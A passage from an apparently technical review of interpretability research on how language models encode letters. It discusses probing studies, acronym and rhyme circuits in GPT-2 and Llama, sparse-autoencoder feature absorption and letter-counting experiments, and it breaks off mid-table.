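In the spelling experiment, the probe always reads a position where the model is about to write a letter, so it can't distinguish information the model holds about a word regardless of the prompt from information that appears because the prompt requires it. Acharya and colleagues designed their study around this distinction. They tested 16 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on common English words of three to nine letters.

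For each word they used a plain sentence and a question:

- The word "cat" appears in this sentence.
- The last letter of the word "cat" is

In the plain sentence, the activations at the tokens of "cat" depend only on the text up to that point, which contains no question. Any information a probe finds there about the letter "t" was therefore encoded without a question prompting it. In the question, the probe reads the activations at the answer position.

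The probes were linear, and no word appeared in both their training and their test data. Acharya and colleagues also measured a word-only floor for each property. For the last letter, a classifier given only the word's length and the unordered set of its letters was right 54.7% of the time, compared with about 15% for always guessing the most common last letter. The following table shows how many percentage points above the floor the probes scored, averaged across the 16 models, for prompts without worked examples.

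| Property | Word-only floor | Word's own tokens, plain sentence | End of the plain sentence | Answer position, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7% | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |

The word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters in every model, although the sentence included no request for this information. The embedding already held a little over half of this signal for the first letter, 73% for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent letter before any layer had processed it.

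Larger models did not reliably hold more of this information at the word. The correlation with model size was close to zero for the first letter and the most frequent letter. It was 0.47 for the last letter, so that signal may grow somewhat with size, but with only 16 models the correlation could be chance (p = 0.066). The signal at the answer position was more clearly related to size, with correlations of 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent letter.

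### What the question adds

The smallest and largest models in the study, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4, show the difference most clearly. Adding the floor back to their scores for the last letter gives these accuracies:

| Where the probe reads the last letter | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Word's own tokens, nothing asked | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| Answer position, after the question | 80.4% | 98.1% |

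In Qwen3-0.6B, the answer position might hold only an imperfect copy of the information at the word. Copying can't fully explain Phi-4, where the information is easier to read at the answer position than at the word, which would not normally be true of a copy. The gap between the two models is small at the word but 18 points at the answer position.

The trend with size holds across all 16 models, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two models from different families. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the answer position gained about 9 points relative to the word's own tokens for the last letter and 13 for the most frequent letter. Size is evidently not the only factor, because the answer position never exceeded the word's own tokens in five models, and only three of those have less than 2 billion parameters. The other two are OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has an unusual architecture,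 and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for any token.

Acharya and colleagues also looked at where in the network the growth happens. At the answer position, the last letter was readable with about 75% accuracy in the first quarter of the layers, whatever the model's size. They suggest that early attention may carry the spelling from the word to the nearby answer position. Accuracy rose again past the middle of the network, and it rose much further in larger models. The effect of asking, measured as the difference in accuracy between the question and the end of the plain sentence, grew by 16 points per tenfold increase in model size in the second half of the layers but did not grow in the first quarter. The effect also grew with size for the most frequent letter, the letter at a given position, and the letter before a given one.

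One weakness of the design is that the question ends right after the word, whereas the plain sentence continues for several more tokens. This difference in distance could account for part of the overall effect of asking. But it is the same for every model, so it can't explain why the effect grows with model size.

The probe might succeed after a question simply because any question about letters brings up a word's spelling. To test this, Acharya and colleagues probed for one property while the prompt asked about another. They probed for the last letter, for example, while asking how many letters the word has. Since the answer was a number, the probe could not succeed by reading the answer to the wrong question. They also used the prompt "Consider the word "cat". The answer is", which leads up to an answer without naming any property. This let them divide the effect of asking into parts:

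| Property the probe reads | Any prompt that leads up to an answer | A question about another property | The matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Letter at a given position | 34% | −5% | 71% |
| Most frequent letter | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| First letter | 47% | 32% | 21% |

For the last letter and the letter at a given position, most of a question's effect depends on asking for exactly that property. This is not true of the most frequent letter, perhaps because finding it involves all the letters of a word and other questions about letters already make some of that information readable. First letters were almost fully readable without any question, so a question could add little.

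The question seems to have its effect after the model has read the word. In "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", the model reads most of the question before it gets to "cat", so it could in principle make the last letter more prominent in the word's own tokens. The last letter was about 6 points easier to read from those tokens than in the plain sentence. But when the researchers put the word before the question, as in "In the word 'cat', the last letter is", the rise was still 4 points. Most of the 6-point rise therefore came from changing two harmless words, and the remaining 2 points were within the range of chance.

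The results also bear on why models can spell a word out but often fail to name the letter at a given position in it, the puzzle Hiraoka and Inui start from. With three worked examples in the prompt, a probe could read the last letter almost perfectly from the best of the 16 models, but its accuracy for the letter at a given position was no higher than about 67% on any model. At every model size, the models' own answers about the letter at a given position were about as accurate as the probe's. So when models fail, a linear probe usually can't read the letter at the answer position either. Spelling a word out avoids the problem because the model only has to continue from the previous letter, without working out which letter is, say, the fourth.

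For the last letter, small models had a different problem. In the three smallest, the probe was 42 points more accurate than the models' answers, compared with 1 point in the three largest. The probe was already 99% to 100% accurate in the largest models, which left little room for a larger gap. After a correction for this ceiling left no clear trend, Acharya and colleagues dropped the claim that larger models get better at using the letter information they encode.

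### How much the embedding holds

Hiraoka and Inui titled one part of their paper "Embeddings do not Know Characters", while Acharya and colleagues found about 70% of the letter signal in the embedding. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 70% is a share of what a linear probe can read at the word beyond the floor, not a share of the word's spelling. For the last letter, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%, with a floor of 55%. A model could still be far from able to spell a word from such an embedding.

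Acharya and colleagues' figure may also be too high, because they kept test words out of the probe's training data but not the tokens in those words. Suppose "farming" and "boating" both end in the token "ing". A probe that has learned from "farming" that this token goes with a final "g" will be right about "boating" without any general ability to read letters from embeddings. The prompts probably made such shared tokens more common, because each word directly follows a quotation mark, and tokenizers are more likely to split a word with no space before it. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they expect to be worst for the last letter at the embedding, and say that keeping whole tokens out of the training data would resolve it.

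Hiraoka and Inui used a different token for each example, which avoided exact repeats, but they did not remove tokens with similar embeddings. Removing such tokens nearly halved the scores in Itzhak and Levy's experiment, so Hiraoka and Inui's scores for the embedding may also be somewhat high.

Evidence that does not rely on probes suggests that models recognize letters more accurately at the start of a word, and that spelling questions are much easier when they can be answered by matching whole tokens. In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) asked small models from the Pythia family whether a given string occurs inside a given word. They briefly trained each model on examples from 200 words to teach it the format, then tested it on more than a million questions. When the string's tokens were also among the word's tokens, every model except the smallest was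 right at least 99% of the time. The researchers set these cases aside as mere matching. On the remaining questions about single letters in simple words, the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 97 for letters at the start, 77 in the middle and 79 at the end. The advantage for first letters agrees with Hiraoka and Inui's results.

When a word is split into several tokens, the embedding of its last token can't contain the letters of the earlier ones, so attention has to bring them together. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of a string in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how often each letter occurs in the whole string. The scores were low at the embedding and rose steeply within the first two or three layers. A comparison with probes trained on shuffled labels rules out chance, but the probes could still have relied on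 the string's length. Even so, the steep rise is what one would expect if early layers collect letters from the earlier tokens. This explanation also fits the higher share that Acharya and colleagues found in the embedding for last letters, because a word's last letter is always in its last token.

Shared tokens might also partly explain why linear probes worked for Acharya and colleagues but not for Hiraoka and Inui. However, MW and JB's linear probes worked on single tokens, so the failure may have more to do with how Hiraoka and Inui trained their classifier than with the embeddings.

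The studies agree much more closely about the later layers. Both found that letters are partly readable at the answer position in early layers, and that their readability rises much more strongly further on. Hiraoka and Inui placed the breakthrough just before the middle of the network in LLaMA3-8B, while Acharya and colleagues compared models and found that the growth with size occurs in the second half. The embedding therefore probably holds much of a token's spelling, with more information about the first letter than the middle ones, and later layers make a particular letter available at the answer position.

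### From a layer to a circuit

A layer where letters become readable is a place to look for a circuit, but is not itself a circuit. A rise in a probe's accuracy can come from a single attention head that copies the letter, from many heads that each contribute a little, or from an MLP that rewrites existing information into a form a linear probe can use. Acharya and colleagues similarly suggest that the late signal may arise because the model combines information spread over several tokens, computes the letter in response to the question, or re-encodes it. They do not identify which mechanism is responsible, and they describe all their results as correlational.

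The late signal may also have no effect on the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a mismatch between where probes can read information and where interventions have an effect, though in a different kind of task. In the model Chameleon-7B, probes could tell spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but interventions had an effect at only some layers. In part of another model, BAGEL, the information was readable only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect. The letter signal could similarly be a by-product of an answer the model has already worked out elsewhere.

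The spelling neurons in LLaMA3-8B come closest to meeting the four tests for a dedicated circuit. They are few, and they work consistently across tokens because Hiraoka and Inui selected them for that consistency. Removing them does some damage, but without a comparison with removing random neurons, it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the spelling neurons. Hiraoka and Inui also did not test whether these neurons do anything besides spelling. Neurons that make the model more likely to write single letters would presumably be just as active when it copies a list of letters. Attention to the word provides even less evidence of a dedicated circuit, because the analysis does not distinguish between individual heads.

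Hiraoka and Inui also conclude that spelling out is "a learned task" and that models rely on heuristics "acquired during training or prompting". They may well be right, but we can't tell from the depth at which letters appear in a finished model whether it learned to spell from spelled-out words in its training text or put together a procedure from more general abilities when it saw the three examples.

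Activation patching could show how a model gets a letter from a word to its answer. One would run the model on "The last letter of the word 'cat' is" and on the same prompt with "dog", then replace the vector at "dog" with the one from "cat", one layer at a time. As long as the answer changes from "g" to "t", later layers are still taking the letter from the word's position. Once the replacement no longer changes the answer, the information has already moved to a later position, and patching individual heads around that layer would show which ones moved it. For the related task of completing an acronym, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) patched the outputs of individual attention heads in this way and identified several "letter mover" heads.

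## First letters and acronyms

To complete an acronym, a model needs only the first letter of each word, and models identify first letters most accurately. Acronym completion therefore seems the most likely character-level task to rely on a small set of specialised parts. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo found such a set, made up of eight attention heads, in GPT-2 small, the 2019 model in which Wang and colleagues had found the John-and-Mary circuit.

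### The acronym task

A typical prompt is "The Cane Knee Lender (", which the model should continue with "CKL". The researchers combined nouns at random, so GPT-2 is unlikely to have seen these acronyms in training. They made 800 such prompts, using only words that the tokenizer splits right after the capital letter (381 of the 6,775 common nouns on their list). By the time the model has to predict the last letter, it has received these tokens:

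The · C · ane · K · nee · L · ender · ( · C · K

Giving each letter its own position makes it easy to follow through the network. But it also removes the usual difficulty of character-level tasks, because the task no longer requires information about which letters are inside a token. The model only has to find the token for "L" with a space before it and output the token for "L" without one.

On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than the highest logit among the wrong letters. The paper describes this as a probability difference of about 90.2%, but 90.2% is the probability the right letter would have if those two letters were the only options (1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.22) = 0.902). The paper doesn't report how many of the acronyms GPT-2 got right.

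### Heads that copy a letter

To find which parts of the model help predict an acronym's third letter, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced "Lender" with another word, such as "Tandem", and patched internal vectors from that corrupted run into the clean one. In the early layers, patching the position of the capital "L" made the prediction much worse. From about layer 8 of 12, patching the answer position made it worse instead. The letter therefore moves from the word to the answer position around there. Patching MLPs made little difference, which makes sense because the task is mostly moving information.

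Patching one head at a time identified four heads, called "letter mover" heads: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). When the model is about to write each of the acronym's three letters, head 8.11 attends mostly to the capital of the corresponding word.

The researchers also tested the part of each head's weights that determines what it copies, which is separate from the part that determines where it attends. They took the embedding of each capital letter with a leading space, passed it through the copying weights of all four heads, and applied the output layer to the sum. The result clearly favoured the same letter without the space, although the pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone. This test used no acronym prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the result. However, it skipped the earlier layers, which would normally have changed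 the vectors before they reached the heads.

### How the heads find the right word

A letter mover head also needs to know which capital to copy. For the second and third letters, the model mainly uses the letters it has already written. When the researchers changed "CK" to "BJ" at the end of the prompt, the model became much worse at predicting "L". A weaker signal with the same information comes from the words themselves. The table shows how this signal and the letter movers work together in the example:

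| Layers | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | Carry information about the "K" of "Knee" forward to the "L" of "Lender" |
| 5–10 | 5.8, with help from 8.11 and 10.10 | Carry that information on to the answer position |
| 8–11 | 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 | Attend from the answer position to the "L" of "Lender" and raise the logit of "L" |

The model has no earlier letters to go by when it predicts the first letter, so it needs some other sign of which word comes first. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the token embedding, but swapping these vectors between the first and third capitals barely changed where head 8.11 attended. The researchers then tested another possible source of position information, the attention each token puts on the special token at the start of the text. This attention tends to fall with distance from the start, because later tokens have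 more earlier tokens to attend to, so it gives a rough measure of position.

Swapping these amounts between the first and third capitals changed where head 8.11 attended. When the researchers also swapped the position vectors, the model on average gave the third word's letter first. Swaps involving the middle word had little effect, perhaps because neighbouring words differ too little in this respect.

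### Whether eight heads are enough

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested whether the eight heads suffice by replacing the output of every head with its average over the dataset and then restoring the eight one at a time. With no heads restored, the logit difference was negative, so the model favoured a wrong letter. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight restored, the model performed slightly better than the full model.

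The circuit is therefore small (under 6% of the model's heads) and sufficient in this setting. However, averaging preserves any signal that an acronym is due and that the next token should be a capital letter. The MLPs also seem to have remained active, since the paper describes starting from a model with every head ablated. The experiment shows that eight heads are enough to choose the right capital letter when the rest of the model is already set up to produce an acronym.

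The evidence that these heads are necessary is less complete. Patching corrupted values into single heads lowered performance, so the individual letter movers matter. But the researchers don't report what happens when all eight are turned off and the rest of the model is left intact. Other heads might then take over, as the backup heads did in the John-and-Mary circuit.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the roles of the eight heads by swapping weights between pairs of them. Swapping two heads that do the same job should barely change the model's predictions. They scored how well different groupings of the heads fit the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published division into three groups scored 0.16, while random groupings averaged −0.18. The best grouping proposed by an AI system scored 0.30, so the published roles have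 some basis but are not the only plausible reading. Haklay and colleagues did not check whether the list of eight heads was complete.

### Words that are a single token

The circuit would be better evidence about letter knowledge if it also worked when the first letter has no token of its own. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used prompts like "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ", in which each word is one token. To predict the "A", GPT-2 must have learned that the token "Amp" begins with that letter. Patching again showed the largest effects for three of the four letter movers (8.11, 9.9 and 10.10). The same heads apparently copy first letters whether those letters are separate tokens or only part of the information the model has learned about a word.

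The three heads don't handle every letter equally well. The researchers used an algorithm that changed the third word until GPT-2 gave the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 of these failures. Words beginning with "A" were about six times as common in the failures as in the original prompts, and words beginning with "S" about three times as common. In the failures with "A", all three heads made the right answer less likely. Head 10.10 did the most damage because it raised the logit of "Q" instead, as it also did in the failures with "S".

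Because the algorithm searched for failures, these numbers don't measure how often GPT-2 gets ordinary acronyms wrong. It is also unclear whether head 10.10 miscopies a letter that the word's vector represents clearly, or whether the vector itself represents the letter poorly. In either case, the circuit only partly passes the consistency test, because the same heads matter across two kinds of tokenization but their output is unreliable for at least two letters.

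### Separate pathways for each letter

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how a different model, a small transformer with 18 layers, completes an acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model answered "DAG". In this model's vocabulary, "DAG" is one token (apart from a marker for capitals), so the model can't copy one letter at a time as GPT-2 does. It has to choose a token that contains all three letters in the right order.

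The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. It consists of many "features", which are often easier to interpret than neurons, and only a few are active at any one time. For a given prompt, the researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is called an attribution graph.

The graph for "DAG" has three main paths. Features for "Digital" activate features that favour tokens with "D" as the first letter. "Analytics" does the same for "A" as the second letter, and "Group" for "G" as the third. These paths meet in features that favour the token "DAG". Each word also affects the output through attention heads, bypassing these intermediate features.

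Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of one word's features at a time, which suppressed the features for that word's letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that favour "DA" followed by any letter, as expected from the graph. So the model seems to process the three letters largely separately before combining them.

As in GPT-2, attention carries each letter from its word to the answer position. The MLPs matter more here, because they amplify the letters at the answer position and help combine them into one token. But the graph leaves out what determines where the model attends, because the method holds attention patterns fixed at their original values. The word "National" had almost no effect on the output in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it works mainly by influencing attention. The graph also covers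 only one prompt, and it adds up the contributions of all the attention heads on a path, so it can't show whether one head or many carry the "D".

### First-letter features with gaps

The features for "Digital" in this graph respond to that particular word. The researchers grouped three of them because only the word's first letter, "D", mattered here. If the model had a clean component for first letters, one might expect a feature that is active on every word starting with "D". Work on sparse autoencoders suggests why such a feature may be hard to find even if the model represents first letters in a general way.

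A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a list of thousands. It is trained to reproduce the vector accurately while using few latents at once. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested hundreds of these autoencoders on first letters, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The task is a good test because the first letter of every token is known, so any gap in a latent's coverage is easy to spot.

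In one autoencoder, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it is inactive on the token "short", even though the model can spell that word and a linear probe finds the "S" in its vector. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of the "S" direction:

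latent 6510 on a typical "S" word: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
latent 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "S" component from latent 1085, switching it off had little effect. They call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general one.

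Absorption occurs because training favors using fewer latents, and since "short" always starts with "S", one latent can cover both facts. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including their own for two other language models, and none of those for Gemma matched the linear probe. The problem remains, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a way to learn features in hierarchies, still uses the first-letter test to measure it.

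This makes it hard to judge claims that a model has or lacks a component for a letter. Someone who looks only at the words that most activate latent 6510 will see a long list of "S" words and may conclude that it is the model's detector for "S". If they then switched it off, "short" would be unaffected, which might suggest that the model has no general way to represent the letter. A circuit described in terms of latents would also need an extra latent for each absorbed word, so it could look large and inconsistent even if the model's own method is simple.

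However, the gaps come from the autoencoder. The linear probe uses one direction for all words that start with "S", including "short", and the experiment with latent 1085 shows that the model depends on that direction. MW and JB reached a similar conclusion about GPT-J's embeddings. Absorption is a good reason to distrust a first-letter latent, but much weaker evidence against a general first-letter direction in the model. A general feature for "D" could be missing from the attribution graph only because Anthropic's substitute for the MLPs is also trained to keep few features active.

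Chanin and colleagues also found that changing the vector at the word has little effect after layer 17 in Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first letter to the answer position. The same movement occurs in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. Chanin and colleagues did not look for the heads responsible in Gemma, so the detailed evidence for letter movers still comes from the older, smaller model.

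### A head that carries sound

Rhyming depends on how a word sounds, which a token's number also doesn't provide. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied rhyming in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe that recovers a word's sounds from its embedding, which gave them a direction for each sound. When they replaced the vowel direction in the embedding of "leet" with the one for the vowel in "let", the model tended to suggest rhymes for the new vowel instead.

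They then patched between prompts that asked for rhymes with different words, such as "clean" (the model's first choice was "keen") and "track" (its first choice was "back"). Head 13 in layer 12 had a restoration score of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the next best component and an average of 0.002. The head attends from the answer position to the word that needs a rhyme. With the logit lens, its output for "plush" favours tokens with similar sounds, including an Arabic token for "sh". The researchers call it a "phoneme mover" head (a phoneme is a unit of sound).

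Llama can rhyme without this head, although a score that far above the rest suggests that the head is specialised. Two heads in layer 14 have nearly the same attention pattern, and the model rhymed normally as long as any one of the three was on. With all three set to zero, it answered with two pieces instead of a single token, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush". Some of these answers still rhymed, so the model seems to have another, less reliable way to rhyme.

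In 100 runs the researchers inspected by hand, the model never found a correct rhyme when the phoneme mover's output did not match the sound of the word. This seems to conflict with the finding that other heads can replace the phoneme mover. One explanation is that in these cases the word's vector lacked clear information about its sound, so none of the three heads had anything useful to copy.

### What else the heads do

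The hardest requirement for a dedicated circuit is that it does little else. García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test GPT-2 on other tasks with their eight acronym heads removed, but several of these heads have other known functions. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, to list the heads of the John-and-Mary circuit from memory, and confirmed that it had memorised the published components. At least four of the eight acronym heads are on its list. Head 9.9 is one of the name movers that copy "Mary" to the answer position. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 carry information from one token to the next, and head 5.8 helps find what followed an earlier occurrence of a token.

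Half of the acronym circuit also helps with a task that doesn't involve letters. Head 9.9 may copy whatever the context requires, whether a name or an initial. The most important letter mover, head 8.11, is not in that half, so it could be more specialised.

More recent models show some of the same sharing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines letter puzzles in a Gemma model, such as working out from examples that "a b c" should become "a b d". The circuit has three stages. In two of them, the leading head was the same as in tasks about identity rules (which items in a sequence match), while the third used different heads. In puzzles where the first letter had to move back by one, the model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time after two examples, but it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

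The best evidence for specificity concerns sound. In Gemma 2 9B, *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies two attention heads that carry information about a planned rhyme to later tokens. The researchers steered the model towards a different rhyme by adding a vector to its activations. Changing only the outputs of these two heads at the last token reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the examples they analysed. When the model answered questions, these heads contributed little and a different head was important. The researchers compared rhyming with only this one other task, and it's not known whether other models rely on so few heads for rhyme. McLaughlin and colleagues did not test Llama's phoneme mover on unrelated tasks.

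For acronyms, the letter-specific part may be the information stored at each word, while the attention heads that move it are largely general-purpose. That would explain why a few heads can handle initials, which only need copying, although Datta and colleagues found no comparable heads for letter counting.

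## Counting the letters in a word

A model only has to copy letters to complete an acronym, but counting the r's in "strawberry" also requires adding up the r's in its tokens. Datta and colleagues searched for attention heads specialised for counting letters and found none. They also argue that models often compute the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. But the answers from the models they studied hardly depended on the word, which makes both results difficult to interpret.

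### Answers that hardly depend on the word

Datta and colleagues tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were the same models further trained to follow instructions. The base models completed sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is". The others received a question and the start of a reply, such as "The number is". There were 10,000 prompts, and the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Each model's most probable next token counted as its answer, so it could not spell the word out first.

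The base models scored close to 33%, and most instruction-tuned models scored around 40%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The base Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer to nearly every prompt, usually "1", while the Llama models divided their answers almost evenly among the three counts. On a balanced set, either pattern gives a score of about 33% without any counting.

The instruction-tuned models mostly switched between "1" and "2". With 10,000 prompts, luck would rarely move a score by more than a percentage point, so a score of 40% means their answers depended partly on the prompt. They may still not have been counting, since a slight tendency to say "2" for longer words would be enough to produce that score.

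Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still answered "1" most of the time and did slightly better than the other instruction-tuned models. Datta and colleagues attribute the higher score to the fact that a letter usually occurs only once in a natural word. But if the prompts were balanced, "1" was right only a third of the time, so this can't be the reason. Either these prompts were not balanced after all, or the model gained the extra points on prompts where it gave a different answer.

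Datta and colleagues also report that Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels, on letters at the start or end of a word, and on words with more tokens. A model that always outputs "1" would show all three patterns, though the paper treats them as differences in difficulty. Such a model's accuracy on any group of prompts is the share of that group with a true count of 1. Vowels repeat more often than consonants. A letter that occurs three times is more likely to be at one end of the word than a letter that occurs once, and a letter at both ends occurs at least twice, so "1" is always wrong for it. Words with more tokens tend to be longer, which leaves more room for repeats. The Llama models stayed near chance in every group, as one would expect if their answers did not depend on the word.

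Using *CharBench*, a benchmark of character-level tasks, Uzan and Pinter (2026) likewise found that counting errors are more closely related to a word's length and the true count than to how the tokenizer splits the word.

### Reading the count with a probe

The models' answers are so poor that any evidence of counting has to come from inside the network. For every letter and layer, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how often the letter occurs. They sampled 1,000 Wiktionary words for each count, stopping at the first count with too few words, and added 1,000 words without the letter. The averages over all letters were high:

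| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token (Qwen2.5-3B) | The count in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| The word's last token (all models) | The count in the word | Above 80% in most layers |
| The answer position (Qwen2.5-3B) | The count in the word | Below 80% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that models encode the letters in each token and combine them into a count for the word with little loss, but then lose some of this information on the way to the answer position. They could read the correct count from inside the model even when its answer was wrong.

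These accuracies have no baseline. A probe for a letter that rarely repeats, such as "q", may only have to choose between 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%. With five possible counts for "e", guessing would score 20%. An average over letters mixes these cases. The comparison between positions has a similar weakness. A single token seldom contains a letter more than once or twice, so predicting its count is probably easier than predicting the count for a whole word. Some of the drop from 90% to 80% may reflect this difference in difficulty rather than lost information.

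Probing studies often include a control task, in which the researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does well, it can memorise labels, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model. Datta and colleagues omitted this step and give three reasons. No test word appeared in the probe's training data, so memorised counts would not help. The model receives only token numbers, which don't reveal a word's letters. Finally, a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

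Testing the probe on new words reasonably addresses the worry about memorised words, though less so for parts of words, since a test word can share its last token with a word in the training data. But a probe can also succeed by using another property of the word that correlates with the letter count, and this works just as well on new words.

Word length is the obvious possible confound. If each letter of a word independently has a 12% chance of being an "e", roughly the letter's share of English text, a 12-letter word is about six times as likely as a 6-letter word to contain at least three e's. Datta and colleagues did not match the lengths of words with different counts of a letter.

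### Removing the shortcuts

Acharya and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data. They mention Datta and colleagues' argument against control tasks but say they don't rely on it, although they didn't use random labels either. They measured a word-only floor for the counting task, then redesigned the task until most of the shortcuts no longer worked.

In the first version of the experiment, they sampled words so that each letter count was about equally common. Because a letter can occur three times only if the word is long enough, length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. Adding the queried letter and the set of letters in the word gave a word-only floor of 68%. With three worked examples in the prompt, probes at the answer position beat that floor in only 2 of the 16 models.

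They then used the same number of examples for every combination of word length and count. Length alone no longer helped predict the count, yet the floor fell only to 61%. One reason was that the queried letter predicted the count 46% of the time, because about half of the questions with the answer 3 were about "e". The other was that the number of repeated letters (the word's length minus the number of different letters in it) predicted the count 59% of the time, since any letter in a word without repeats occurs exactly once.

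The final version therefore used only words in which exactly two letters repeated earlier ones. For example, "tattle", "letter" and "severe" each have six letters, four of them different, but contain one, two and three e's respectively. For each combination of word length and letter count, Acharya and colleagues also chose the queried letter at random from letters that occurred with every count at that length.

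| Version of the task | Length alone | Repeated letters alone | Queried letter alone | Word-only floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 44% | not given | not given | 68% |
| Lengths matched | 27% | 59% | 46% | 61% |
| Final version | 25% | 27% | 22% | 40% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 27% on the final version, so length, repeats and the queried letter no longer helped. Knowing which letters the word contains, but not how often each appears, would still score 40%. Probes at the answer position beat this 40% baseline in 14 of the 16 models with worked examples in the prompt, and in all 16 without them. The best result with examples was about 66%, 26 points above the baseline.

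So models do encode something about letter counts that these shortcuts can't explain. This result supports part of what Datta and colleagues claim, but even the best model's 66% is far from a reliable count. We also can't tell from it how much of their 80% came from shortcuts. Each of their probes dealt with only one letter, which stopped the choice of letter from revealing the answer, but length and repeats still could. Their probes also had to recognise words without the letter, which takes knowledge of letters but no counting.

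About half of the signal above the floor remained when the prompt contained no question about the count. When the question was present, the signal did not clearly grow with model size, unlike the signal for last letters.

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was also much smaller in this study. With worked examples, the probe was about 10 points more accurate than the model on the final version of the counting task, in both the smallest and the largest models. By contrast, in Datta and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the answer position scored below 80% while the model scored about 33%.

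The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the prompts may explain some of the difference in their results. Acharya and colleagues call sentence completion without examples a "degenerate format" for testing what a model can answer, because larger models tend to continue the sentence instead of answering. Datta and colleagues gave their base models exactly this kind of prompt. But those models did mostly produce a digit, and the instruction-tuned models also did badly with ordinary questions, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

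### Looking for heads that carry the count

Datta and colleagues patched the residual stream, the MLPs and the individual attention heads to find out which parts of the model affect the answer. In each prompt pair, the corrupted prompt had a different word, a different letter or both, so the search could also find heads that register only the letter in the question.

Information about the word and the letter moved to later positions from the middle layers onwards, but no single head stood out as carrying it. Datta and colleagues report mild restoration of less than 5% scattered over many layers, and infer that the information is "fragmented across multiple heads". They also looked at where the more influential heads attend and found no pattern they could interpret as moving letters from the word to the answer position.

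The paper says these were the heads with a restoration score of at least 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with restoration of less than 5%, or 0.05 on the same scale. The 5% may refer to whole attention layers or to averages over many prompts, and the 0.3 to particular positions or prompts, but the paper does not explain this. The discrepancy matters because a head that reliably restored 30% would be a strong candidate for part of a circuit. Llama's phoneme mover head, for example, scored 0.48. If such heads exist, the finding is that their attention is hard to interpret, not that no head matters much.

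The way Datta and colleagues averaged the scores makes low values more informative than usual. They weighted each score by its own size:

average = sum of (|score| × score) ÷ sum of |score|

If a head scores 0.4 in one case and 0.02 in ten others, its ordinary average is 0.05, but its weighted average is 0.27. A head that was important in only a few cases should therefore have shown up. A head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may not have, because its positive and negative scores cancel out.

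A more serious problem is which prompts they used. They kept a pair only if the model's preference for the right answer (its logit minus the average of the other two) was positive on the clean prompt and at least 0.5 lower on the corrupted one. Some filter of this kind is necessary, since patching can't restore a right answer that was never there. But consider a model that favours "1" whatever the word is, with these invented logits:

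| Right answer | Its logit | Average of the other two | Preference | Passes the first condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
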